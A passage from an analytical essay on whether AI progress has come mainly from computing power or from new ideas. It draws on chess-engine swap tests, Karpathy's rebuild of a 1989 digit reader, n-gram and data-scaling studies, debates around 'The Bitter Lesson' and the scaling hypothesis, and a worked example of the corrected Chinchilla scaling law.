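Christiano also asked testers to leave out opening books and endgame tables if making them took more compute than the old programmers had. Leaving them out would remove some of the knowledge gained from large computers, but not what developers had learned by testing on those computers.

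hippke (2021) chose Rebel 6 as the old program in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. It came from a family of programs that had won a computer world championship in 1992. Rebel lost its first 1,000 games against Stockfish, so its strength could not be measured from them. He then rented a server and played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, with 128 megabytes of memory for each program and no opening books or endgame tables. Rebel drew 18 and won none.

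From these draws he estimated that Stockfish 13 was 941 points stronger than Rebel, give or take 63. Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 at this setting, which put Rebel at about 2,689 on the modern server. On a 90 MHz Pentium in the 1990s, Rebel had been rated 2,415. Roughly 200 times as much compute had therefore added 274 points, or 23% of the difference between Rebel's rating on the Pentium and Stockfish 13's on modern hardware. He attributed the other 77% to the change of program.

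Those percentages depend on the order of the swap. Combining Rebel's results with the table for Stockfish 8 gives four ratings:

| | About 90,000 positions per move | 17.5 million positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2,870 | 3,302 |

If a user replaces the computer first and the program second, the computer accounts for 274 of the 887 points, or 31%. In the opposite order, it accounts for about 430 points, or 49%. These figures are rough, because the ratings come from different lists and each program does a different amount of work per position, but the better program clearly gained more from the same increase in compute.

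The split between hardware and software also changes with the period. Between 2013 and 2021, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Giving Stockfish 3 that increase closed about half of its gap to Stockfish 13, according to one rating list. It needed 32 times as much compute to draw level. Rebel needed to search about 800 times as many positions per move as Stockfish 13 to play equally well.

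Christiano later used hippke's further tests with Fritz, which won the 1995 computer world championship. A modern program could have won that title with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. By this measure, hardware had improved more than software. Software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old program can hardly reach it on any computer.

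Chess thus provides evidence that both ideas and computing power matter. With better ideas, a home computer of the mid-1990s could have played at the world champion's level. IBM reached that level with cruder methods and more power. At three minutes a move, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, about 2,000 times as many as Rebel did on the server. But the old methods have not reached today's standard of play on today's ordinary hardware.

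### Go, weather forecasts and proteins

Where nobody has run old programs on new computers or new programs on old ones, statistics provide weaker evidence. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of data on the performance and computing power of systems in several fields. They calculated how much of the variation in performance was associated with variation in computing power.

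In chess the answer was 88%, and each tenfold increase in compute went with 242 more Elo points. At that rate, Rebel's 200-fold increase should have gained it about 550 points, but it gained only 274. Diminishing returns probably explain part of the difference. The rest arises because systems with more compute also tended to be newer and to have better algorithms, so the regression counts the effect of those algorithms as an effect of compute. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power.

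In Go, compute explained only 49% of the variation, although the computing power of Go programs had grown about a hundred-billion-fold since 1990. Go has so many legal moves that looking ahead as chess programs do quickly becomes hopeless. Progress came in part from Monte Carlo tree search, a method introduced in 2006 that judges a move by sampling possible continuations of the game. Neural networks that evaluate positions came later. One reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that KataGo, a neural Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core even when it barely looks ahead. Older programs cannot match it even on large clusters. But here too, training the network took modern hardware.

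The compute-shortage claim fits weather forecasting much better. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Smaller boxes give better forecasts, but halving their size in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much calculation. Compute explained 73 to 94% of the variation in temperature errors, depending on how many days ahead the forecast was. Forecasters can also test the cause directly by letting a model run longer than a daily forecast would allow and seeing whether the result improves. But they also gained satellites and better measurements over the same decades, so better data may explain some of the improvement that appears to come from compute.

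The figure for predicting the shapes of proteins was 87%, but it is based on only five systems. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and could determine the computing power used for only these five. Two of them were versions of AlphaFold, which introduced new methods as well as using more compute. Five such data points can't show whether the methods or the compute mattered more.

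### The digit reader of 1989

The best swap test for neural networks is a small one. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, rebuilt it in 2022. His laptop finished the training in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank images from MNIST, a later collection of handwritten digits, and he had to guess some details of the design. He then added techniques from the intervening 33 years, one after another, without enlarging the network:

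| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| As LeCun and colleagues reported it | 102 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 | 4.1% |
| With a modern loss function | 87 | 4.4% |
| And a modern method of adjusting parameters | 72 | 3.6% |
| And training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.2% |
| And dropout and ReLU | 32 | 1.6% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. ReLU is a function that turns negative signals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

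Together these techniques removed about 60% of the errors. They were also practical on 1989 hardware. The longest training run made 80 passes over the images, compared with 23 originally, so it would have taken up to 12 days on the Sun. Reading a digit with the finished network would have taken no longer than before.

A faster computer alone helped much less. Karpathy trained the original version for longer on the same images and saw no substantial improvement, because the network already fitted those images almost perfectly and needed to improve on unfamiliar ones. With only a faster computer, LeCun's group would have had the same digit reader in 90 seconds.

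Some of that help came from more data. With 50,000 training images, the error rate fell to 2.7% without any of the new techniques and to 1.25% with them. Someone in 1989 would have had to collect and label those images. The gain from data also required more computing. The first of these runs made 100 passes over the images, which is 30 times as much training as the original and would have taken about three months on the Sun.

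This experiment also has the usual weakness of running new ideas on old machines. Karpathy could try a technique and see the result within minutes, but in 1989 each trial would have taken from three to about twelve days, and most ideas fail. He also judged each step by its errors on the test images, which makes the final figure look slightly better than it should. A miniature Transformer for images did worse than the 1989 design, which was about the same size. This suggests that the Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit changes with the amount of compute.

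He concluded that he would eventually have been stuck in 1989 without a bigger computer. So for reading digits, LeCun's group could have avoided more than half of its errors on its own workstation with ideas it didn't yet have, but the next gains required a larger network and a faster machine.

### Plain networks on graphics chips

Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Lugano did the opposite and ran an old method on a modern chip. By 2010, specialists in digit recognition were using increasingly elaborate methods. For *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), the team went back to plain networks, in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. They trained them by back-propagation, a method from the 1980s that works backwards from the network's error to find how each parameter should change.

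Their best network had 12 million parameters and misread 35 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with the previous record of 0.39%. Training it took 114 hours on a graphics card, which was about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. On the processor alone, training would have taken more than six months.

At the rate it trained LeCun's network, the Sun workstation of 1989 would have needed over 700 years to train one of the 2010 networks. LeCun's network took three days and used about 64,000 connections in each of some 168,000 training presentations, or about 10¹⁰ connection uses in all. Training the 2010 network took more than 10¹⁵ adjustments of single connections.

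Cireşan and colleagues wrote that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their result is good evidence for this in digit recognition, but the method was not quite as simple as the title suggests. Before every pass, the program rotated, stretched and distorted all 60,000 training images, partly to imitate the small movements of a writer's hand, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Without these changes, a network with so many parameters would probably have memorised its training set. Seven years earlier, in 2003, other researchers had published the hand-movement distortions and reached an error rate of 0.40% with a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of connections to every part of an image. Their better design came within five digits in 10,000 of the later result with far less hardware.

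Old methods and new chips then succeeded on photographs too. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, AlexNet, in the contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The correct label was among AlexNet's five best guesses for 85% of the pictures, ten percentage points more than for the previous year's winner. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, AlexNet differed from LeCun's networks of the 1990s mainly in size. It had 60 million parameters, while a network from 1998 had 60,000. Two graphics cards trained it hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have.

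LeCun could not have trained such a network in the early 1990s, and he would not have had the pictures either. The contest alone used 1.4 million of them. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, calculated that students would need more than 18 years to select and label the full collection, but she finished it in two with paid workers recruited online. The pictures were not enough by themselves. The winners of 2010 and 2011 had the same contest data but made only modest progress with a different method, support vector machines.

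AlexNet also used ReLU and dropout, which the networks of the 1990s lacked, so its victory can't show how well a 1990s design would have done at the same size. For image recognition, compute and data were both necessary, and most of the ideas, but not all, came from the old design.

Hinton helped popularise back-propagation in 1986. In talks after AlexNet's success, he gave four reasons why the method had disappointed at first. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, and the computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers had also chosen the networks' starting parameters badly and used the wrong kind of non-linear function for the neurons. His second reason matches Moravec's estimate. The last two problems came from missing ideas that would have taken almost no extra computing power to use.

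The digit experiments suggest that the last two mattered less than the first two, at least for small images. Cireşan and colleagues used an older S-shaped function and plain random starting parameters, but still trained networks with up to nine hidden layers. Karpathy found that adding ReLU to the 1989 network helped little by itself. Both may have mattered more on larger problems, where training is harder.

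### Counting words in trillions of tokens

For language, we can test a much older method, the n-gram model. It predicts the next token by counting, without a neural network or gradual learning. A 5-gram model takes the last four tokens of a passage, finds every place in its text collection where they occur in that order, and counts what came next. If "in the middle of" is followed by "the" in 60% of cases, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6.

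*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a modern quantity of text, 5 trillion tokens, and removed the limit on the length of the sequence to be matched. The model finds the longest ending of the passage that occurs anywhere in the collection and counts what followed it. The accuracy test used a smaller collection of 360 billion tokens, after documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts had been removed.

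The ordinary 5-gram model correctly predicted 29% of the tokens in human-written documents. The version with no limit on context length predicted 47%, and over 75% where it could match at least 15 preceding tokens, which is impressive for a model that only counts. It did well at completing long words, common phrases and names.

The model was poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next. The median match covered only six preceding tokens, so for many predictions the model did not use anything earlier in the passage. If a story introduces a doctor on the first page and mentions her again on the third, the last six tokens may not indicate who she is. The model can find a longer match only if somebody has already written the same sequence, and most long sequences are new.

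The model also gives zero probability to any continuation that never followed the matched words. Because the loss for a token is −ln *p*, one such token makes the average loss infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated a loss-based score for the counting model only after blending its predictions with those of neural models. Blending improved the predictions of even a model with 70 billion parameters, because the two kinds of model often fail on different tokens.

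The experiment tests extra data more than extra compute. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took one large server about two days, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a neural model on them. The full index of 5 trillion tokens fills about 35 terabytes, so even counting on this scale was impossible on early computers. But once the index exists, the method can hardly use more compute, whereas a neural network can use more to adjust more parameters and draw on more of the passage.

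Counting n-grams, the oldest simple method for language, does not produce a modern language model even with a modern amount of text. The claim that scale alone explains progress has to rest on a simple method that keeps improving with more compute. LSTMs trained at larger scale are a fairer test than n-gram counts because they learn from the text instead of only counting word sequences.

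## What the success of simple methods shows about the difficulty of AI

Many people who have watched language models improve conclude that AI is an easier problem than it once seemed. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Today's language models rest on a few simple ideas, mainly a large network that learns to predict the next token.
2. They perform far better than most experts expected.
3. So AI has needed fewer hard discoveries than most experts thought.
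4. So the remaining distance to human-level AI is probably shorter than they thought, too.

Supporters of the argument claim that some simple methods keep improving with scale, and that researchers underrated them for decades. The argument doesn't apply to every simple method, since counting word sequences falls far short of a modern language model even with trillions of tokens.

### More text instead of better methods

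Early evidence for that claim came from work on a grammar checker at Microsoft Research. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) considered whether to develop better learning methods or train existing ones on much more text, and they tried the extra text first.

The task was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody had to label training examples by hand, because the writer of any well-edited text has already chosen the right word. Earlier researchers had nevertheless trained on less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion and tested four methods. Accuracy rose by a roughly equal amount with each tenfold increase in text and was still rising at a billion words. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion, which removed about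 two thirds of the errors. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, compares the methods more directly. The worst method, trained on about 20 million words, beat the best one trained on a million. The simplest method looked only at the neighbouring words and picked the candidate that had appeared between them most often. Trained on 10 million words, it beat every other method trained on a million.

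The companion paper also contains evidence against relying on simple methods. The simplest program was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion. The choice of method therefore still mattered, and tests on small collections had been a poor guide to it. Banko and Brill also examined the errors that one of the better methods made after a billion words. More text might have corrected 57% of them. It would not have helped with another 42%, because the clues the program used did not settle the choice. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* adds that even a billion words are too few to estimate the frequency of some words reliably.

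It was essential that the text already contained the correct answers. When Banko and Brill let their programs label additional text themselves, accuracy improved a little and then declined. For most language tasks of the time, such as marking the grammar of a sentence, people had to supply the answers. Next-token prediction doesn't require this, because every text already contains the token that comes next. This is a large part of why developers could later train on trillions of tokens.

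Google's translation researchers found a similar pattern. Their system used an n-gram model to score how closely each possible translation resembled normal text. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the standard way to score word sequences that never occurred in training, takes into account how many different words a given word has followed. "Francisco" is common but nearly always follows "San", so it gets a low score after anything else. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, introduced a much cruder rule. If the full sequence is missing from the training data, the program drops its first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies that sequence's score by 0.4. They called this Stupid Backoff because they did not at first believe such a simple rule could work.

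Brants and colleagues trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens, with up to 300 billion different n-grams. As the data grew, the quality of Stupid Backoff approached that of Kneser-Ney, a more refined method, but did not clearly surpass it. Stupid Backoff's main advantage was that it needed less computation. Processing 31 billion words with Kneser-Ney took 400 machines two days. By 2014, better software had allowed other researchers to build a full Kneser-Ney model from 975 billion tokens.

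Both cases support the view that researchers had spent too much effort on refinement and too little on scale. But they are better evidence about the role of data than about the role of compute, and neither program came close to understanding a page of text.

### From "The Bitter Lesson" to GPT-3

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turned such cases into a general rule. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then progress levels off, and eventually a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which relies on search or learning and uses much more computation.

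He gives four examples. In chess, deep search beat programs that imitated human understanding of the game. Search also won in Go about twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, which use statistics to infer the most likely words in a recording. In computer vision, neural networks that learn which features to detect replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

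These cases are real, but Sutton chose them because they fit his argument, and he did not count projects in which large amounts of computation achieved little, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computers. Chess also does not show that ideas were unimportant, since a home computer with better software could probably have matched Deep Blue.

Sutton's rule is also narrower than many people who cite it think. Search and learning are themselves ideas, and somebody has to find versions of them that keep improving. Sutton believes the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build only the methods that let a machine discover that complexity. He doesn't claim that anyone has found all of those methods, and he has since doubted that language models are a good example of his lesson.

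A year later, OpenAI's GPT-3 became the argument's most famous example. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, made the fullest case for its importance. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2 the year before, but its design dated essentially from 2018. Training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost an estimated 5 million dollars. When users gave GPT-3 a few examples of a task, such as unscrambling anagrams, it could often solve a new case. OpenAI had not trained it for those tasks, and its parameters did not change while it did them.

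Gwern had expected the benefits of scale to fade before 100 billion parameters, but he took GPT-3 as evidence for what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that works well at any size, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because such behaviour is the easiest way to solve all the tasks in the data.

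His explanation of why next-token prediction might be enough measures a model's loss in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People reach roughly 0.7. As a model approaches that level, the remaining improvements are small but hard to achieve. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person would lower the average loss by less than 0.02 bits, and remembering whether someone in a story is dead would lower it by even less. Training on prediction therefore rewards every skill that makes text more predictable, and nobody has to design each skill separately.

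Gwern admits he never found this convincing in advance. He thought the required text might not exist, the network might have to be impossibly large, or the design might stop improving. He knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that the abilities would appear where they did.

One of his figures exaggerates the improvement. He writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he calculated the first number with base-2 logarithms, and the second comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. On the natural scale, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the reduction was about a quarter, and even this comparison uses losses measured on different texts. If a reduction of a quarter was enough to produce such new abilities, loss is a poor predictor of what a model will be able to do.

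Gwern's predictions had mixed results. He expected training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, and Llama 3 used about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3. But he had imagined models with trillions of parameters, and Llama 3 has only 2.3 times as many as GPT-3, though it was trained on about 50 times as much text. He also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, because few organisations believed in scaling. But in a May 2022 follow-up, he listed large models from Facebook, DeepMind and Google, and complained that people now called the benefits of scale too obvious to mention.

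*Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie's letter on the year in AI (2025), is a more recent statement of the same view, which it calls the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces to Moravec's 1976 essay. Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision. In early 2021, he was shocked when a simple system with far more pre-training compute made his approach obsolete. He reports that many senior engineers had a similar experience in 2025, when colleagues who had publicly doubted language models began using them for daily work.

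His letter is good evidence that knowledgeable people were surprised, which is step 2 of the argument. It is weaker evidence about what caused the progress, because an engineer who sees a model repair code can't tell whether compute, better data or a new kind of post-training made the difference.

### How much the success should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far step 3 follows from step 2. Suppose someone began with a 30% belief that human-level AI needs only a few insights. She thinks that simple methods had a 0.6 chance of succeeding as they have if this is true, and a 0.2 chance if AI really needs many insights. The calculation is:

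- few insights needed, and success: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- many insights needed, and success: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- updated belief that few are needed: 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14) ≈ 56%

She should now think it slightly more likely than not. But the result depends heavily on the 0.2, which is the number people disagree about most:

| Chance of this success if AI needs many insights | Updated belief that it needs few |
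|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 39% |
| 0.6 | 30% |

Two people can agree about everything a model does and still reach opposite conclusions from its success. If one thinks that writing fluent text and code requires most of human intelligence, they will choose a number near the top of the table, while the other may choose one near the bottom because they think a machine can do these things largely by recombining what people have written. The second person will learn little from the success.

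GPT-3 used nearly the same method as GPT-2, so treating them as separate successes counts some of the same evidence twice. Once GPT-2 had worked, a larger version was more likely to work under either hypothesis, so GPT-3's success should raise the belief by less. If each counted as a separate success with these chances, the belief would rise too far, to 79%.

Sceptics' written predictions show what they expected before they knew the outcome. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that their abstract reasoning would remain weak compared with their other abilities. Later results are hard to reconcile with this. Albanie cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for them. In early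 2024, the best model METR had measured succeeded half the time on tasks that take skilled people about 5 minutes. By late 2025, the figure was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error.

The sceptic could fairly reply that the prediction was about larger models, and that developers had meanwhile added new forms of post-training. But the sceptic would then be conceding that the additional ideas took only a few years to find.

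### Whether the methods are really simple

One objection to step 3 is that ideas that are simple to state, as those behind language models are, may still have been hard to find. The code of a four-digit lock takes a second to write down, but finding it may take 10,000 attempts. Neural networks had existed for decades before researchers introduced the Transformer, and many of the other designs they tried are now forgotten.

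Gwern believes that older networks that read text one step at a time would probably have worked too, and that the Transformer mostly saved compute. If several designs work, researchers had a better chance of finding one. But he offers no experiment to support this belief, and his hypothesis applies only after somebody has found an architecture that scales. He also recalls that when he first became interested in AI, in 2004, there were no general algorithms that anyone could simply give more compute.

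The search also took a long time because each trial was slow on old computers. Faster computers may shorten future searches, but only for ideas that researchers can test in small experiments.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, disputes step 1, objecting that the simplicity is partly an illusion. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply published about a week after Sutton's essay, he argues that human ingenuity has only moved, from writing knowledge into programs to designing the network and training procedure and labelling the training data.

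Brooks's main example is the convolutional network, whose designers built in the knowledge that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this from examples would make training many times more expensive. The example soon became weaker. Gwern points to image Transformers, which have much less of this structure built in but competed with the best specialised designs when trained on enough images. At the size of the 1989 digit reader, however, a Transformer did worse than the convolutional design. Built-in knowledge thus saves compute and data, and matters less as both become plentiful.

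Brooks's point about labels is stronger. He describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. A person would have noticed that the sign was red. If engineers fix such errors by collecting and labelling more pictures, he argues, they are building in knowledge as surely as if they had programmed it. Pre-training on text mostly avoids labels, but it relies on facts, arguments and instructions that billions of people had already written down for their own purposes, and that developers could use cheaply. Data cleaning and post-training then require more human judgment.

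This shows that language models did not acquire their knowledge from arithmetic alone. Whether it shows that AI is hard depends on what "hard" means. Cleaning text and keeping thousands of chips running are laborious, but a company can hire people to do them, whereas it can't buy a scientific idea that nobody has discovered. By 2022 EleutherAI, a group that began with volunteers, had trained a model with 20 billion parameters. It was much smaller than the largest models of the time, so the engineering was a serious obstacle, but it did not depend on one laboratory's secret.

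Brooks also objects to how much data and power neural networks need. He notes that people often learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from a vast number, and that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20. He expected slower progress in chips to make the problem worse. In fact training runs kept growing, largely because companies bought more chips. But he was right that universities would be unable to afford the largest experiments. His comparison with people suggests that there are better learning methods nobody has found yet. If human-level AI requires them, step 4 fails even if current models needed few discoveries.

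### Which methods the available chips favour

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea may succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if other ideas are just as good. This held neural networks back for decades, because ordinary processors were slow at the many parallel multiplications they need. Engineers then found that graphics chips, developed largely for video games, did these multiplications very well. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in images, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

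Other ideas may still lack suitable hardware. Hooker mentions capsule networks, a design by Hinton and his colleagues meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. Some of its operations run poorly on current chips, so researchers can't easily find out how well it would work at scale. The Transformer, by contrast, suits graphics chips well. Unlike an LSTM, it can process all the tokens of a passage at once in training, which uses more of the chip's capacity.

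Hooker's account weakens the history in "The Bitter Lesson", since some of the methods that Sutton counts as failures may have lost because they needed a different kind of computation. Her account weakens step 3 less, because that step requires only one workable route with few discoveries, even if luck made that route available. Luck also isn't the only thing that determines which hardware exists. IBM built special chips for Deep Blue because its engineers already knew that searching more positions improved the machine's play.

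This could either strengthen or weaken step 4. A neglected method might make human-level AI much cheaper than it looks now. But if the current methods reach a limit, researchers may need both a new idea and new chips to run it on, because, as Brooks points out, chip designers are increasingly tailoring their products to existing networks.

### Whether the models are as good as their scores

Step 2 assumes that good test results reflect general ability. But a model can also do well because its training data contained similar questions, or because the test measures a narrow skill. The network in the stop sign example performs well until the picture changes in a way that would not confuse a person.

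Albanie, who now works on evaluating AI models, thinks their abilities are becoming general while the tests remain specific. He helped combine the results of many tests into a single score. That score has risen steeply, but it can't prove that a general ability exists, because the method was based on the assumption that one does.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Gwern complained that no one could have predicted GPT-3's range of abilities from its standard language scores. The daily use that Albanie describes is therefore informative, because engineers bring problems that no test designer selected, though they may remember the successes better than the failures. On balance, step 2 seems safe if it claims only that the models can do much more than most experts expected, but less safe if "perform better" means that they understand as people do.

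### From past success to the remaining distance

Even if AI has needed few discoveries so far, the remaining work may need more, because researchers may have solved the easy parts first. In Banko and Brill's experiment, more text corrected a large share of the errors, but a growing proportion of those left needed a different approach. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post that responds to Albanie, makes a similar objection about language models as a whole. It argues that compute is necessary but not sufficient, because intelligence must switch between recognising patterns and reasoning with symbols, which requires a new architecture. The post gives no measurement of where the present architecture will fail.

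According to Gwern, DeepMind's position in 2020 was between this one and his own. Its researchers believed that they would have to invent equivalents of the brain's parts one at a time, and that each would then improve with scale. Gwern guessed that this would take them another decade or two. On that view, success with language means that one part was easier than expected. This should make us somewhat more hopeful about the others, since the experts who misjudged language may have misjudged them too, but the other parts could also be harder than those experts expect.

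AI could also be far off even if it needs few new discoveries. Banko and Brill needed ten times as much text for each further gain in accuracy. No new idea was necessary, but after a billion words, the next gain would have taken ten billion and the one after that a hundred billion.

Gwern quotes a story by the physicist Edward Teller that illustrates the difference. In 1939 Niels Bohr said that nobody could separate the uranium for an atomic bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. When he later came to Los Alamos, he told Teller that the Americans had done just that. If AI is in a similar position, the time it will take depends mainly on how much more computing capacity must be built, which we can't infer from the number of discoveries made so far.

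## What more training compute buys: scaling laws

Training compute gives diminishing returns, as extra text did for Banko and Brill. Since 2020, developers have been able to estimate those returns before paying for a large run. They use scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, training data or training compute.

### How researchers measure a scaling law

The method is to train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to a larger run. In the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues did this in three ways. One of them went as follows:

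1. They chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.
2. For each budget they trained models of several sizes. The larger models got fewer tokens, so every run on a given budget took the same compute.
3. They plotted the final loss against model size. Each budget produced a valley, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had seen too little text. The bottom of the valley gave the best size for that budget.
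4. They plotted the nine best sizes against compute on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten. The points lay close to a straight line, which they extended to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, about 190 times their largest budget.

A straight line on such axes represents a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in compute changes the other quantity by the same factor.

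Kaplan and colleagues had found power laws for Transformers two years earlier, using models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. With the best choice of model size, loss fell in proportion to compute *C* as *C*^−0.05, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The loss of a model with 6 very wide layers was within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers. This supports the scale-alone claim, because it suggests that much of the work spent refining network designs was wasted. But the study compared only Transformers, so it can't show that an older design would have done as well.

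This first law allowed prediction error to keep falling toward zero, and Kaplan and colleagues knew that it had to fail eventually because nobody can predict text perfectly. They also noticed that two of their trends would contradict each other at around 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that Transformers might reach their best possible performance there. Llama 3 later used over 40 times that much compute. The contradiction arose because Kaplan and colleagues expected developers to add training text only slowly as compute grew, which turned out to be a poor strategy.

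### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, and *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training on a limited sample of text. The second term shrinks only as *N* grows and the third only as *D* grows, so an enormous model trained on little text still has a large third term.

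The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needed about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. One cause was rounding. The other, which the original team confirmed, was that the fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up.

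| | *E* | *A* | α | *B* | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

With the corrected constants, the best ratio is again about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods in the Chinchilla study.

### A worked example

Take Gopher's budget, *C* = 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Since *C* ≈ 6*ND*, choosing the size also fixes the amount of text. The loss is lowest at

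*N* = (α*A*/β*B*)^(1/(α+β)) × (*C*/6)^(β/(α+β)) = 0.1196 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.5126,

which is about 72 billion parameters and leaves enough compute for 1.33 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is then 1.8172 + 0.0806 + 0.0766, or 1.974. The same calculation for larger budgets gives:

| Training compute | Best size (parameters) | Best amount of text (tokens) | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
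| 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 times as much | 235 billion | 4.1 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 times as much | 766 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| Unlimited | – | – | 1.817 | 0 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, and the second lowers it by 0.035. Each removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, and halving that remainder takes about 49 times the compute. The model trained on the smallest budget gives the correct token a typical probability of 13.9%. A hundred times the compute raises this to 15.2%, and no amount of compute could raise it above 16.2%.

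The floor is uncertain. Nobody has measured it directly, and its standard error of 0.03 is nearly as large as the gain from the second tenfold increase. With the original constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.80 at the largest budget, which is below the corrected floor. The losses also depend on the text and on how the developers split it into tokens, so they can't be compared with those of other model families.

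Extrapolating loss to moderately larger models works fairly well. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits a formula of this kind to 221 of the Chinchilla runs, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, and predicts the loss of 24 larger models with an average error of 1.3%. But at a loss of 2, that error is 0.026, half the reduction from the first tenfold increase. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicted loss poorly when there was a fiftyfold gap in compute between the models used for fitting and those to be predicted, and that the predictions got worse as the gap widened.

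Part of the trouble may be that the formula treats size and data as separate. *Skaling* (2026) lets them interact, as Kaplan's version did. On one collection of training runs, this cut the error by about two thirds for models larger than those used in the fit, but it barely improved the most distant predictions. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that differences in training set-up and curve fitting can also lead to significantly different conclusions. Scaling laws are therefore a good guide to the next training run but not to one several steps later.

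### Why the two studies gave different advice

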